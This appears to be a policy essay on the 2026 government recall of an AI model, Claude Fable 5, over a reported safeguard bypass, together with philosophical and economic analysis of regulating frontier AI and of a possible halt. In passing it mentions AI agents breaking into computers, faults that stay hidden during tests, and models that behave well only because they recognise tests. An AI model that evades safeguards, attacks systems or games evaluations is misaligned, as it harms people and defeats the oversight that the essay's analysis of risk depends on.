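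There was no published standard for scoring a bypass. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would consider how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability and on the range of attacks. It might score higher on ease of use in a real attack, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. The companies would be writing the standard by which governments judge them, so regulators should test it before relying on it.

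Notice is the hardest test to apply, because warning the public about an unrepaired flaw also warns criminals. A private letter and a short deadline can be reasonable in an emergency. But the flaw was just as dangerous at noon on Friday as at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic needed engineers to work out what the order required. A few hours' more notice would probably have been safe, since officials had already been discussing the problem with the company.

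The evidence was thin at the time and remains mostly private. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had described the bypass to it only verbally. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, handled such assessments. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but the department should explain how its experts' opinion led to a worldwide recall.

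Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order. An ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter needs no approval from them, even though it is the more drastic step.

Anthropic could apply to the Commerce Department for a licence, negotiate or sue. It negotiated, sending senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law for challenging federal agencies in court, which makes such a case harder to bring. The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the judge may have little left to decide.

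### This administration and any other

Some of what went wrong was due to the people involved. Trump was feuding with the company and his defence secretary celebrated its trouble, which others in their positions might not have done. The Trump administration had also rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have brought the trained parameters of AI models under ordinary export controls. Ten days before the recall, Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, but his Commerce Department then required a licence by private letter.

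Other faults would probably recur under any government. Officials who believe they face an emergency will use whichever existing power works fastest, even if Congress wrote it for something else. They will often depend on companies for the facts, as these officials depended on Amazon and then on Anthropic. Once they have used a power, companies will find their later requests harder to refuse. Kessler told the committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the testing process in the June order. That process is formally voluntary, but after the recall companies may not feel free to decline.

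The recall is awkward for advocates of restraint because declining to legislate leaves the government's power to recall models in place. Congress had given nobody a specific power to recall an AI model, but the government recalled one anyway, with fewer safeguards than a licensing law would normally contain. Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing regime. When Lutnick eased the licence requirements on 26 June, he expressly reserved the right to change them again.

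The episode also offers some support for acting quickly. The government acted three days after the launch and reversed itself 18 days later, while a full hearing before any action might have taken months. A better law could let officials suspend a model at once but require them to give written reasons within two days and get an independent technical check within a week. The suspension would end unless a judge renewed it. The law would also have to stop officials from using export controls to avoid those conditions.

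Congress would still have to decide how serious a danger must be to justify an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act's condition for such an order is an imminent catastrophic risk. The bypass Sacks described might have met that condition, but the one Anthropic described would have fallen far short of it.

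## Binding developers who doubt the danger

Anthropic thought the government was wrong about Claude Fable 5, but it withdrew the model because the order left it no real choice. Any binding rule on frontier AI will eventually force some developers to comply with decisions they disagree with, and some of those developers will be right. Amodei worried about this mostly for others, since his company has supported many of the laws that would bind it.

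People who oppose regulation have different things to lose from it. A large company that thinks the danger is exaggerated loses time and profit, but it has lawyers, lobbyists and other products. A small developer, or one that releases open-weight models, might lose its whole business. Users may lose a product even though they built nothing dangerous themselves. People abroad may lose it too, and they cannot vote for or against the legislators responsible.

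Doubt alone does not excuse anyone from a law. A driver who is sure he can handle four drinks still has to obey the limit, because other people use the road, but he does not have to agree with it. Similarly, SB 53 requires a sceptical company to publish and follow a safety framework, but the company may go on thinking the framework is pointless. A halt to frontier AI development would coerce the company far more, because it would shut down its main work.

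### Harm that only might happen

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic account of when a state may coerce people, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others", never merely for his own good. He considered selling goods to the public a social act, so a company that releases a model comes under society's authority whatever it believes about the risk.

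This principle permits regulation but does not establish when it is right. Mill warned that harm to others, or the probability of it, does not always justify interference. He thought that liberty no longer protected conduct that posed a "definite risk of damage", but he did not explain how likely or well established a risk must be to count as definite. After the break-ins of 2026, the risk that an AI agent will attack a stranger's computers surely counts. It is much less clear whether the risk of an existential catastrophe does, because worried forecasters' and sceptics' estimates of it still differ by more than a hundredfold.

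Mill also feared that governments would abuse the power to prevent crime, because almost anything a free person does could make some crime easier. A general-purpose model is an extreme case, since it can help with nearly any task, including criminal ones.

Mill's own example was poison. He thought the state could ban it if people bought it only to commit murder, but they also need it for useful purposes. He would therefore require a warning label, which no buyer could reasonably object to, and a register of each buyer's name, address and stated purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because that would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate uses. For AI, published test results would resemble the label and customer records would resemble the register, while a licence for every release would be closer to the certificate.

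The analogy has limits. A register deters a poisoner because the police can trace him afterwards, but tracing the culprit after an engineered epidemic would do little to undo the harm. A register also depends on a seller who keeps records, whereas people can download and copy an open-weight model anonymously.

Mill also thought that a law making a product hard to obtain infringes the buyer's liberty, not the producer's or seller's. On this view, if the June recall of Fable violated anyone's liberty, it was the users'. Legislators who hear mainly from developers may be missing the users' stronger objection.

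### Nozick on risk and compensation

The philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state, asked when a risk becomes serious enough to forbid. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treated a person's rights as a boundary that others may not normally cross without consent. He then asked how likely an action must be to cross that boundary before taking the risk itself violates those rights.

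One answer Nozick considered was to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid the act if the result reached a fixed value, so that graver harms would be forbidden at lower probabilities. If the value were $10 and a life counted as $10 million, nobody could impose a one-in-a-million chance of death on another person. But the same rule would allow people to steal $9, and defenders of natural rights hold that stealing even a penny is a violation. If the value were a penny, the limit on the chance of death would fall to one in a billion, which might rule out driving past a pedestrian. Nozick found no principled way to set the value.

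He described three ways a state could treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person compensates anyone harmed, or allow it if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Paying only the victims fails in the cases people fear most, because a developer cannot compensate the dead and may not have enough money for the survivors. Paying everyone exposed could be ruinous. Suppose a model gave each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. At $10 million a life, the developer would owe each person $10, or $80 billion in total, which is more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

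If the state forbids the act instead, Nozick thought it might owe compensation to the person it restricts. He imagined a man with epilepsy whom the state forbids to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and now he has to pay for taxis. Nozick thought the people who are safer as a result should compensate him for this disadvantage. But he thought nothing was owed to someone prevented from playing Russian roulette on a neighbour, or to a manufacturer barred from using an efficient but dangerous process. The manufacturer loses profit but can still earn a living in other ways.

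A developer barred from releasing a model is usually more like the manufacturer. Anthropic continued to sell its older models in June, so if the danger justified the recall, the company was owed nothing under Nozick's principle. A small company whose only product was a banned open-weight model would have a better claim, because Nozick thought that someone who lost his only way of earning a living might deserve compensation. A Canadian programmer might also have had a claim, because the June order, as Lutnick wrote it, denied foreigners a tool that their American colleagues could keep.

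Nozick admitted that he had not fully worked out this principle. One difficulty is that the result depends on how people describe an activity. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but a sceptical developer could say that it was just writing software, as millions of people do.

The principle also applies only if the risk is serious enough to forbid, which a sceptic denies. Nozick came closest to addressing this when he discussed people who punish wrongdoers themselves instead of relying on a common authority. He would let others stop them from using a procedure that nobody knew to be safe, even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard objected that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit".

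Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, largely sides with Rothbard. He would allow force against an aggressive act, such as an armed robber's attempt to enter a house, but not against conduct that only raises the probability of harm. He concedes in a footnote that this rule would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. This gap is serious for frontier AI, because people who fear the technology regard training a new model as a dangerous experiment. Warren also notes that believers in natural rights disagree about whether an imminent catastrophe would justify overriding those rights.

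### The people who never agreed to the risk

Bystanders can also object that they did not consent. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* argued in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone else that AI more capable than humans should exist. Stuart Russell told AP in December 2026 that the companies say their success could well end human life, and he called this "comparable to playing Russian roulette". If he is right about the danger, Nozick's view implies that people may stop the companies without compensating them.

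Nozick also discussed an argument by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose ordinary risks. Each driver accepts danger from other drivers in return for the freedom to drive. The argument works poorly for frontier AI, because most people will never train a frontier model. Many of them benefit from using one, but a farmer who never uses AI would face the same engineered epidemic as its heaviest users.

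A sceptical developer could reply that AI is more like a railway than Russian roulette. Nozick pointed out that trains endanger passers-by as much as Russian roulette would if the gun had enough chambers, and society permits trains because they are valuable. The developer and the bystander therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous and how valuable AI is.

Requiring everyone's consent would not resolve this dispute. If each person exposed to a risk had a veto, a single objector could stop any model or any railway. Giving each developer a veto over regulation would likewise let a single sceptic block it. A ban also lacks the consent of patients who might have benefited from the model. A society therefore needs a procedure that can bind people on either side.

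Bystanders still have a better claim than developers in one respect. The developer chose the activity, expects to profit from it and could recover money lost to a mistaken rule, while nobody can compensate a person killed by a model. This favours putting more of the burden on developers, though less clearly if a rule also causes deaths by delaying medical advances.

### Who has to prove what

Advocates of regulatory restraint want governments to show that a danger exists before they act, while supporters of a halt want developers to show that their systems are safe before they continue. If neither can be shown, development continues under the first standard and stops under the second.

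Nozick suggests that graver harms need a smaller probability to justify a restriction, which implies that the burden of proof should shift with the stakes. If one harm is a thousand times worse than another, a thousandth of the probability would justify the same restriction. But that rule alone would let anyone justify a restriction by imagining a large enough disaster, so people who want one should first have to explain how the harm could happen and offer some evidence, such as a test result or an incident. The developer should then have to answer, because it has the model and the records, and it cannot fairly demand proof of danger while refusing the tests that might provide it.

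Regulators can also reasonably require more assurance before a release that cannot be reversed. The government restored Fable after 18 days, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. For the same reason, legislators should need more evidence for a permanent ban than for a rule they can easily repeal.

A developer should also be able to meet the burden of proof. Frazier quotes Amodei's view that an honest search for evidence could "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". If no result would satisfy a regulator, demanding proof amounts to a ban. Less restrictive rules should require less evidence. The break-ins of 2026 are ample reason to make developers monitor their agents, but would not by themselves justify a halt.

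### What a majority can authorise

Elected legislators have a better claim than company executives or their critics to decide how much risk is acceptable, and most Americans want them to act. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in the September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it too fast. Around eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

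Mill distrusted majorities that interfered in people's private lives, but he thought they were more often right about duties to others, because they were judging conduct that affected them. A majority can reasonably choose to wait longer for better AI rather than accept a particular risk. Engineers have no special authority over that choice, because it is about values.

But majority opinion doesn't make a danger real or a badly designed rule effective. Concern about speed also doesn't show what people fear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who were asked to choose leaned towards worrying about economic disruption over AI escaping human control. A law requiring tests for biological weapons would do little to reassure a truck driver who fears losing his job to AI.

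Poll results also depend on the question asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and people generally preferred to slow it down. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The two polls may be compatible, since a pause sounds temporary, but legislators could not learn from either how long a waiting period should last.

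Voters are even less sure who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach. But 28 per cent wanted the industry in charge, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI.

A majority's authority over sceptics depends partly on giving them a fair chance to change its mind. A company that loses a vote in Congress can publish its evidence and campaign for repeal. Companies had no such chance before the private letter in June. People abroad have even less influence, although American models expose them to many of the same risks and American bans can deprive them of the same products.

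### Reducing the coercion

| Means | Whom it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Small developers | Startups dispute how much it spares them, and it does nothing for a large sceptical company |
| Expiry date | Anyone bound by a rule that proves unnecessary | A useful rule may lapse too |
| Compensation | People who lose their livelihood or a tool they depend on | It could reward companies for building dangerous models |
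| Liability with insurance | Developers whose models really are safe | Insurers cannot cover the largest losses |
| Appeal | Developers with evidence that the regulator is wrong | It may take too long to save a product |

An expiry date also shifts the burden of proof to the law's supporters. Sceptics have to persuade Congress to repeal a permanent law, but if a law lapses after three years, its supporters have to persuade Congress to renew it, with three years of evidence to draw on.

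Compensation would make the most sense when the government has made a mistake. If officials suspended a model and a judge found their evidence inadequate, the government could pay customers' switching costs and part of the developer's loss. Officials would then have a reason to check their evidence before acting, though they might also hesitate in a real emergency. Paying for every blocked model would be a bad idea, because a company could build something dangerous to be paid not to release it. Nozick ruled out such payments because he thought a person who had to stop endangering others could recover at most his losses from the restriction, not the price he could have charged for stopping.

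Compulsory insurance would let a sceptical developer release its model if it could persuade an insurer to bear the risk. If the law required $1 billion of cover and insurers put the chance of paying it in full at one in a thousand each year, the cover would cost about $1 million a year plus their margin. If they put the chance at one in fifty, it would cost at least $20 million a year. The developer would not need to convince Congress that its model was safe, and the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

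Compulsory insurance would work much better for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face than for catastrophes. Insurers have few past cases on which to base a price, and none could pay for an epidemic that killed millions. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but the Act also caps their liability, so victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the cap. Nozick noticed that a rule against acting without insurance would also stop some people who would never have harmed anyone. A small developer that no insurer would accept could be one of them.

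A right of appeal is probably the cheapest of these protections, and it gives a developer who is right to doubt the danger a way to prove it. It would help other people only if the law also let customers appeal, including those abroad, who have no vote on American rules.

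## Weighing lost growth against catastrophe

Even when a legislature is entitled to impose a rule on people who doubt the need for it, the rule can still cost more than it is worth. Economists usually check this by multiplying the harm the rule might prevent by how much the rule reduces the probability of that harm, then comparing the result with the rule's cost.

### The break-even sum

Suppose a rule on frontier AI would cost $100 billion, and the catastrophe it guards against would kill all 340 million Americans. US agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they write safety regulations, so the loss would be about $4,420 trillion. The rule pays if

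reduction in probability > cost ÷ loss = $100 billion ÷ $4,420 trillion ≈ 1 in 44,000

The $13 million comes from choices about small risks, such as the extra wages people want for slightly more dangerous jobs, not from what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The method becomes less reliable as the risks grow, since $4,420 trillion is almost 150 times what the country produces in a year.

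The same division gives a break-even point for two costs from earlier examples.

| Measure | Cost | Smallest reduction in risk that pays |
|---|---|---|
| A year of audits for five developers | $50 million | 1 in 88 million |
| The rule above | $100 billion | 1 in 44,000 |
| A year's delay, if AI would have brought 10 per cent growth | $2.4 trillion | 1 in 1,800 |

Almost any rule seems worthwhile on these figures. Even the sceptics in Rosenberg's debates put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 830, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed just under half of that risk. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that this is an advantage, because governments that also counted all future generations might have to reduce the risk even if that demanded extreme sacrifices from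 people now alive, which no democracy would accept. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

But a rule must still achieve the required reduction, however small, and nobody can measure a change of 1 in 44,000 in the chance of an event that has never happened. A rule may even raise the risk, for example by driving researchers to a less careful country. Suppose the $100 billion rule has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 1 in 50,000, so the rule fails because it needs a reduction of at least 1 in 44,000.

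The calculation also has to include deaths caused by delay. About three million Americans die each year. If a model would prevent 5 per cent of those deaths and the rule delayed it by a month, 12,500 people would die as a result. Valued at $13 million each, those deaths add about $160 billion to the cost and raise the break-even point to about 1 in 17,000.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If the worst plausible event would kill 100,000 Americans, the $100 billion rule has to cut its probability by 1 in 13 to justify its cost. This calculation is therefore most useful for cheap measures, which are worth adopting even if their supporters have greatly exaggerated the benefits.

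### How much more wealth is worth

The break-even sum counts an extra dollar as equally valuable however rich people become. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, showed how much depends on that. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* but carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society should continue until

v(c) = g/δ

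where *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk each year, *g/δ* is 10. Society should then keep using AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, *g/δ* is only 5, and society should stop at once.

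How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, the optimal choice in the model is then to run AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before. At the same yearly risk, it is then optimal to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the cumulative chance of extinction is 4 per cent.

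In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year.

| Value of *γ* | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

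In the middle column, unlimited wealth seems worth hardly more than 10 per cent growth when *γ* is 2 or 3, because satisfaction has a ceiling. With *γ* at 2, people today are at 6 on the model's scale and nobody can get above 7, and ordinary growth would take them part of the way anyway. Longer life has no such ceiling, so halving the death rate makes a far larger risk acceptable. Amodei's forecast of very fast growth therefore matters less to this argument than whether AI would cure fatal diseases.

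People would also disagree about the gamble for reasons unrelated to AI, such as wealth. In the model, the poor have more to gain from extra consumption, so they should accept more risk than the rich.

Jones left out the possibility that waiting or funding research could make AI safer. He also treated a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction would be much worse. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. Houlden later found that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

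The model also gives strange results when the future has more weight. If AI brings unlimited consumption and *γ* is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 per cent, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because the model includes the longer lives of every future generation, a benefit few legislators would accept as a reason to risk extinction.

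In a later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, took AI development as given and asked what prevention was worth. At $10 million a life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent. His rule for the best level of spending is

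share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

With deliberately low figures, this gives 0.01 × 1 per cent × 180, or 1.8 per cent. The 0.01 means that raising spending by 1 per cent would cut the risk by 0.01 per cent, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones's fuller calculation gives a central estimate of 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes a 1 per cent risk, and that prevention could remove at most half of that risk, while spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The average over a wide range of assumptions was above 8 per cent, though the best amount to spend was zero where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

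Nobody has measured that effectiveness, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was. Safety researchers probably could not usefully spend even 1 per cent of American GDP, about $300 billion a year. Still, funding research need not delay any model, so this paper supports public funding of safety work better than it supports a halt.

### Adopting the technology gradually

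The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new one will lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the industries using it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. An industry should adopt it only if

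extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is how often disasters would strike if it is, and *η* is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The lasting loss includes the damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

In their example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, *λ* is 5 per cent a year and *η* is one half. The chance of getting stuck is therefore 0.5 per cent in the first year. For the safest industries, getting stuck would mean a loss equivalent to 50 years' output, so the new technology would have to be at least 25 per cent more productive to justify immediate use. In the most dangerous industries, no productivity advantage would be enough.

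Every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. The probability that it is the disastrous kind falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, then under the equation the safest industries switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, the safest industries should switch sooner, after about nine years, but the most dangerous should wait almost 60. A fast-improving technology does more lasting damage if an industry cannot abandon it, while a delay gives up little compared with the very long period of benefits that follows. Faster improvement is a reason to wait longer only if the possible damage is large; if the damage is small, it is a reason to adopt sooner.

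Private companies would switch to the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each industry's use of it by the amount of damage the companies don't bear, or keep it out of the most dangerous industries until it had proved fairly safe. Either policy requires a regulator to know roughly how much harm AI could do in each industry, so Hayek's objection applies to both.

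The very slow pace also depends on an assumption that they question. In their model, society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology, so waiting reduces output but doesn't slow learning. If people discover the dangers mainly through use, a ban would keep them ignorant. The model is also a better guide to using AI than to developing it. If a developer lost control of an AI system during training, an industry's refusal to adopt it might protect nobody.

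### The deaths that delay would cause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent system that shared human goals could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If success would give them 1,400 years, launching at once raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 per cent:

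(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

Waiting is often better than launching at once, because researchers can use the time to reduce the risk. Bostrom therefore calculates the best delay:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

In this formula, *p* is the risk today, *r* is how fast research reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months, which leaves the risk at almost 19 per cent. Another year of research would cut it by about two percentage points, but in the model the deaths during that year would cancel the gain.

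*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives the best delay under other assumptions, each added to the ones above it. The risk again falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumption | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
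| People dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The delays are short largely because Bostrom simplifies the death rate. To give people 40 more years on average, he assumes a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. With that lower rate, his formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. That is probably too long, because the death rate will rise as people now alive grow older, but it suggests that the model greatly overstates the harm of a short wait.

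In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best policy is usually to move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready and then pause for months or a few years. Researchers would learn most at that stage, because they could study the actual system. A late pause is hard to arrange, though, if rivals are close behind or if nobody can tell when the dangerous stage has begun.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström attacked Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy and leaves out important considerations. The largest is the loss of every future generation if humanity dies out. A parent who would risk an operation for herself might refuse it if failure would also kill her children and prevent any grandchildren from being born.

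She can also refuse her own operation, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than is sensible for humanity as a whole. This is a reason not to let a few executives decide the timing.

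### Option value

A decision-maker who waits may learn something that changes the decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open in the meantime "option value." Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to wilderness in 1974. A government that preserves a valley can still build there later, but it cannot restore the valley after building, so it should require more than a small expected profit before it builds.

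As an example with invented figures, suppose an AI model would bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would cause $150 billion in damage. The expected value of releasing it now is $20 billion minus $15 billion, or $5 billion. Suppose instead that the developer spends a year on a test that would reveal the flaw, loses $2 billion of the benefits by waiting, and releases the model only if it is sound. The expected value is then 90 per cent of $18 billion, or $16.2 billion. The option of waiting is therefore worth the difference, $11.2 billion.

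The advantage disappears if the test reveals nothing. The developer would release the model a year late with the same risk, and the expected value would fall to $3 billion.

Releasing a model to learn about its flaws is a better option if the developer can withdraw it before it does much harm. Suppose the flaw would show up in use after causing $5 billion in damage, and the developer would then switch the model off. Releasing the model immediately is worth 90 per cent of $20 billion minus 10 per cent of $5 billion, or $17.5 billion, which is more than waiting for the test is worth. This reasoning applies much better to a model that customers reach over the internet, like Claude Fable 5, than to an open-weight model that anyone can copy.

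The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, holding companies liable for harm after it happens works better than restricting them in advance. Liability lets companies try things and learn from the results, as long as any harm is small enough for them to pay for.

Bostrom's work on safety tests shows how a regulator could learn while waiting, using a rule that allows a launch soon after repeated good results and delays it after bad ones. In his simulations, this worked better than fixing the date in advance. The rule works only if officials and companies let the results change their decisions. They may easily fail to, as staff did when they let OpenAI's hacking tests continue after the June alert.

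Governments also have options to protect. *Radical Optionality* argues that building the capacity to govern AI is justified now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. Officials who train inspectors in advance can still decide to do nothing, but they cannot wait for an emergency to start training them.

A temporary halt would preserve the option of building superintelligence later, but it would be worth much less if nobody could lift it. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become permanent. Chips and training methods might also improve during the halt, so AI capabilities could jump dangerously when development resumed.

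### Precaution against catastrophe

Option value still requires some estimate of probabilities. Under stronger forms of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a possible serious harm even when the evidence is uncertain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this would forbid almost everything, including regulation. For instance, a government that delays a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease.

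Sunstein therefore proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes. If the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a reliable probability, a government may reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The government should still consider the cost and prefer the cheapest precautions that work. If experts can estimate the probabilities, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is usually better.

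Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition and perhaps the second, given how widely estimates of existential risk differ. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, so they might find it harder than other sceptics to resist Sunstein's rule. They could answer that a story about superintelligence needs some evidence before it counts as a possible outcome.

The stronger objection is that a halt could also end in catastrophe, through a war over an illegal data centre, a lead for an authoritarian government, or a pandemic that better AI might have stopped. A rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case would probably still favour a halt, since extinction is worse than a terrible war. But the rule would favour a halt even if war were likely and extinction almost impossible, which is why Sunstein wanted to limit it to cases where nobody knows the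 odds.

The narrow principle gives clearer guidance on measures that carry no catastrophic risk of their own. Monitoring AI agents, reporting incidents and testing whether models can help people make biological weapons all cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, and none is likely to start a war.

### The numbers that decide the answer

The models disagree less about economics than about a few numbers.

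| Unknown | If it is high | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How fast extra wealth loses value | Growth justifies less risk | How much more people pay for safety as they get richer |
| Lives that advanced AI would save | Delay costs more | Clinical trials and death rates |
| How much can be learned without release | Waiting is worth more | The share of later problems that tests had already found |
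| Difficulty of withdrawing a model | Caution before release is worth more | Recalls and practice shutdowns |
| How much safety research reduces the risk | Spending on it is worth more, and a delay may be | The same tests, repeated on each new model |

Economists could narrow the first range with existing data. In Jones's model, a person who is 10 per cent richer pays about 12 per cent more for the same safety if *γ* is 1, and about 22 per cent more if it is 2. US agencies usually assume that this payment rises no faster than income. That is closer to the first case and would justify more risk. But evidence from ordinary pay rises is a poor guide to how people would feel about becoming 55 times richer.

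A model may identify a promising drug in a day, but doctors need years to find out whether it helps patients live longer. For this reason, Bostrom expects even nearly superintelligent systems to have little immediate effect on death rates, which weakens the case for rushing to release them.

The rate of safety progress is probably the most useful number to measure soon. In Bostrom's first model, with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best policy is to launch at once if research reduces the risk by 1 per cent a year, wait about nine years if it reduces it by 10 per cent, and wait about four if it reduces it by 50 per cent. Developers could estimate this rate by running the same tests on every new AI model and letting outsiders check the results. Falling rates of misbehaviour would be encouraging, but models might be behaving better only because they recognised the tests.

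## What evidence would justify a halt

A government may have to decide on a halt long before anyone has measured those numbers. To justify drastic measures, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January 2026, with enough detail to write rules that could work. He was partly reacting to the debate of 2023 and 2024, in which, he thought, some of the least sensible people had demanded extreme action without evidence and made a backlash inevitable.

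The evidence must be detailed because legislators may not be able to write a useful law if they know only that a danger is real. If researchers proved that one frontier model in a hundred would eventually attack its operators, but could not tell which, a legislature could only ban them all or accept the risk.

Amodei's standard is hard to reconcile with his own view of the odds. According to AP, he said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". On a break-even calculation, those odds would justify any halt that prevented the disaster and cost less than a quarter of the damage it would cause. He can defend the standard by arguing that a halt would not prevent the disaster, or that one person's estimate is not the sort of evidence that should bind everyone else.

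His essay also gives reason to fear that the evidence will come too late. He warns that a fault could arise in training and stay hidden during tests and small-scale use, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

The break-ins of 2026 do not meet his standard for a halt, because governments have hardly tried lighter measures, such as limits on what agents can reach. A halt is the least burdensome effective measure only if those would fail.

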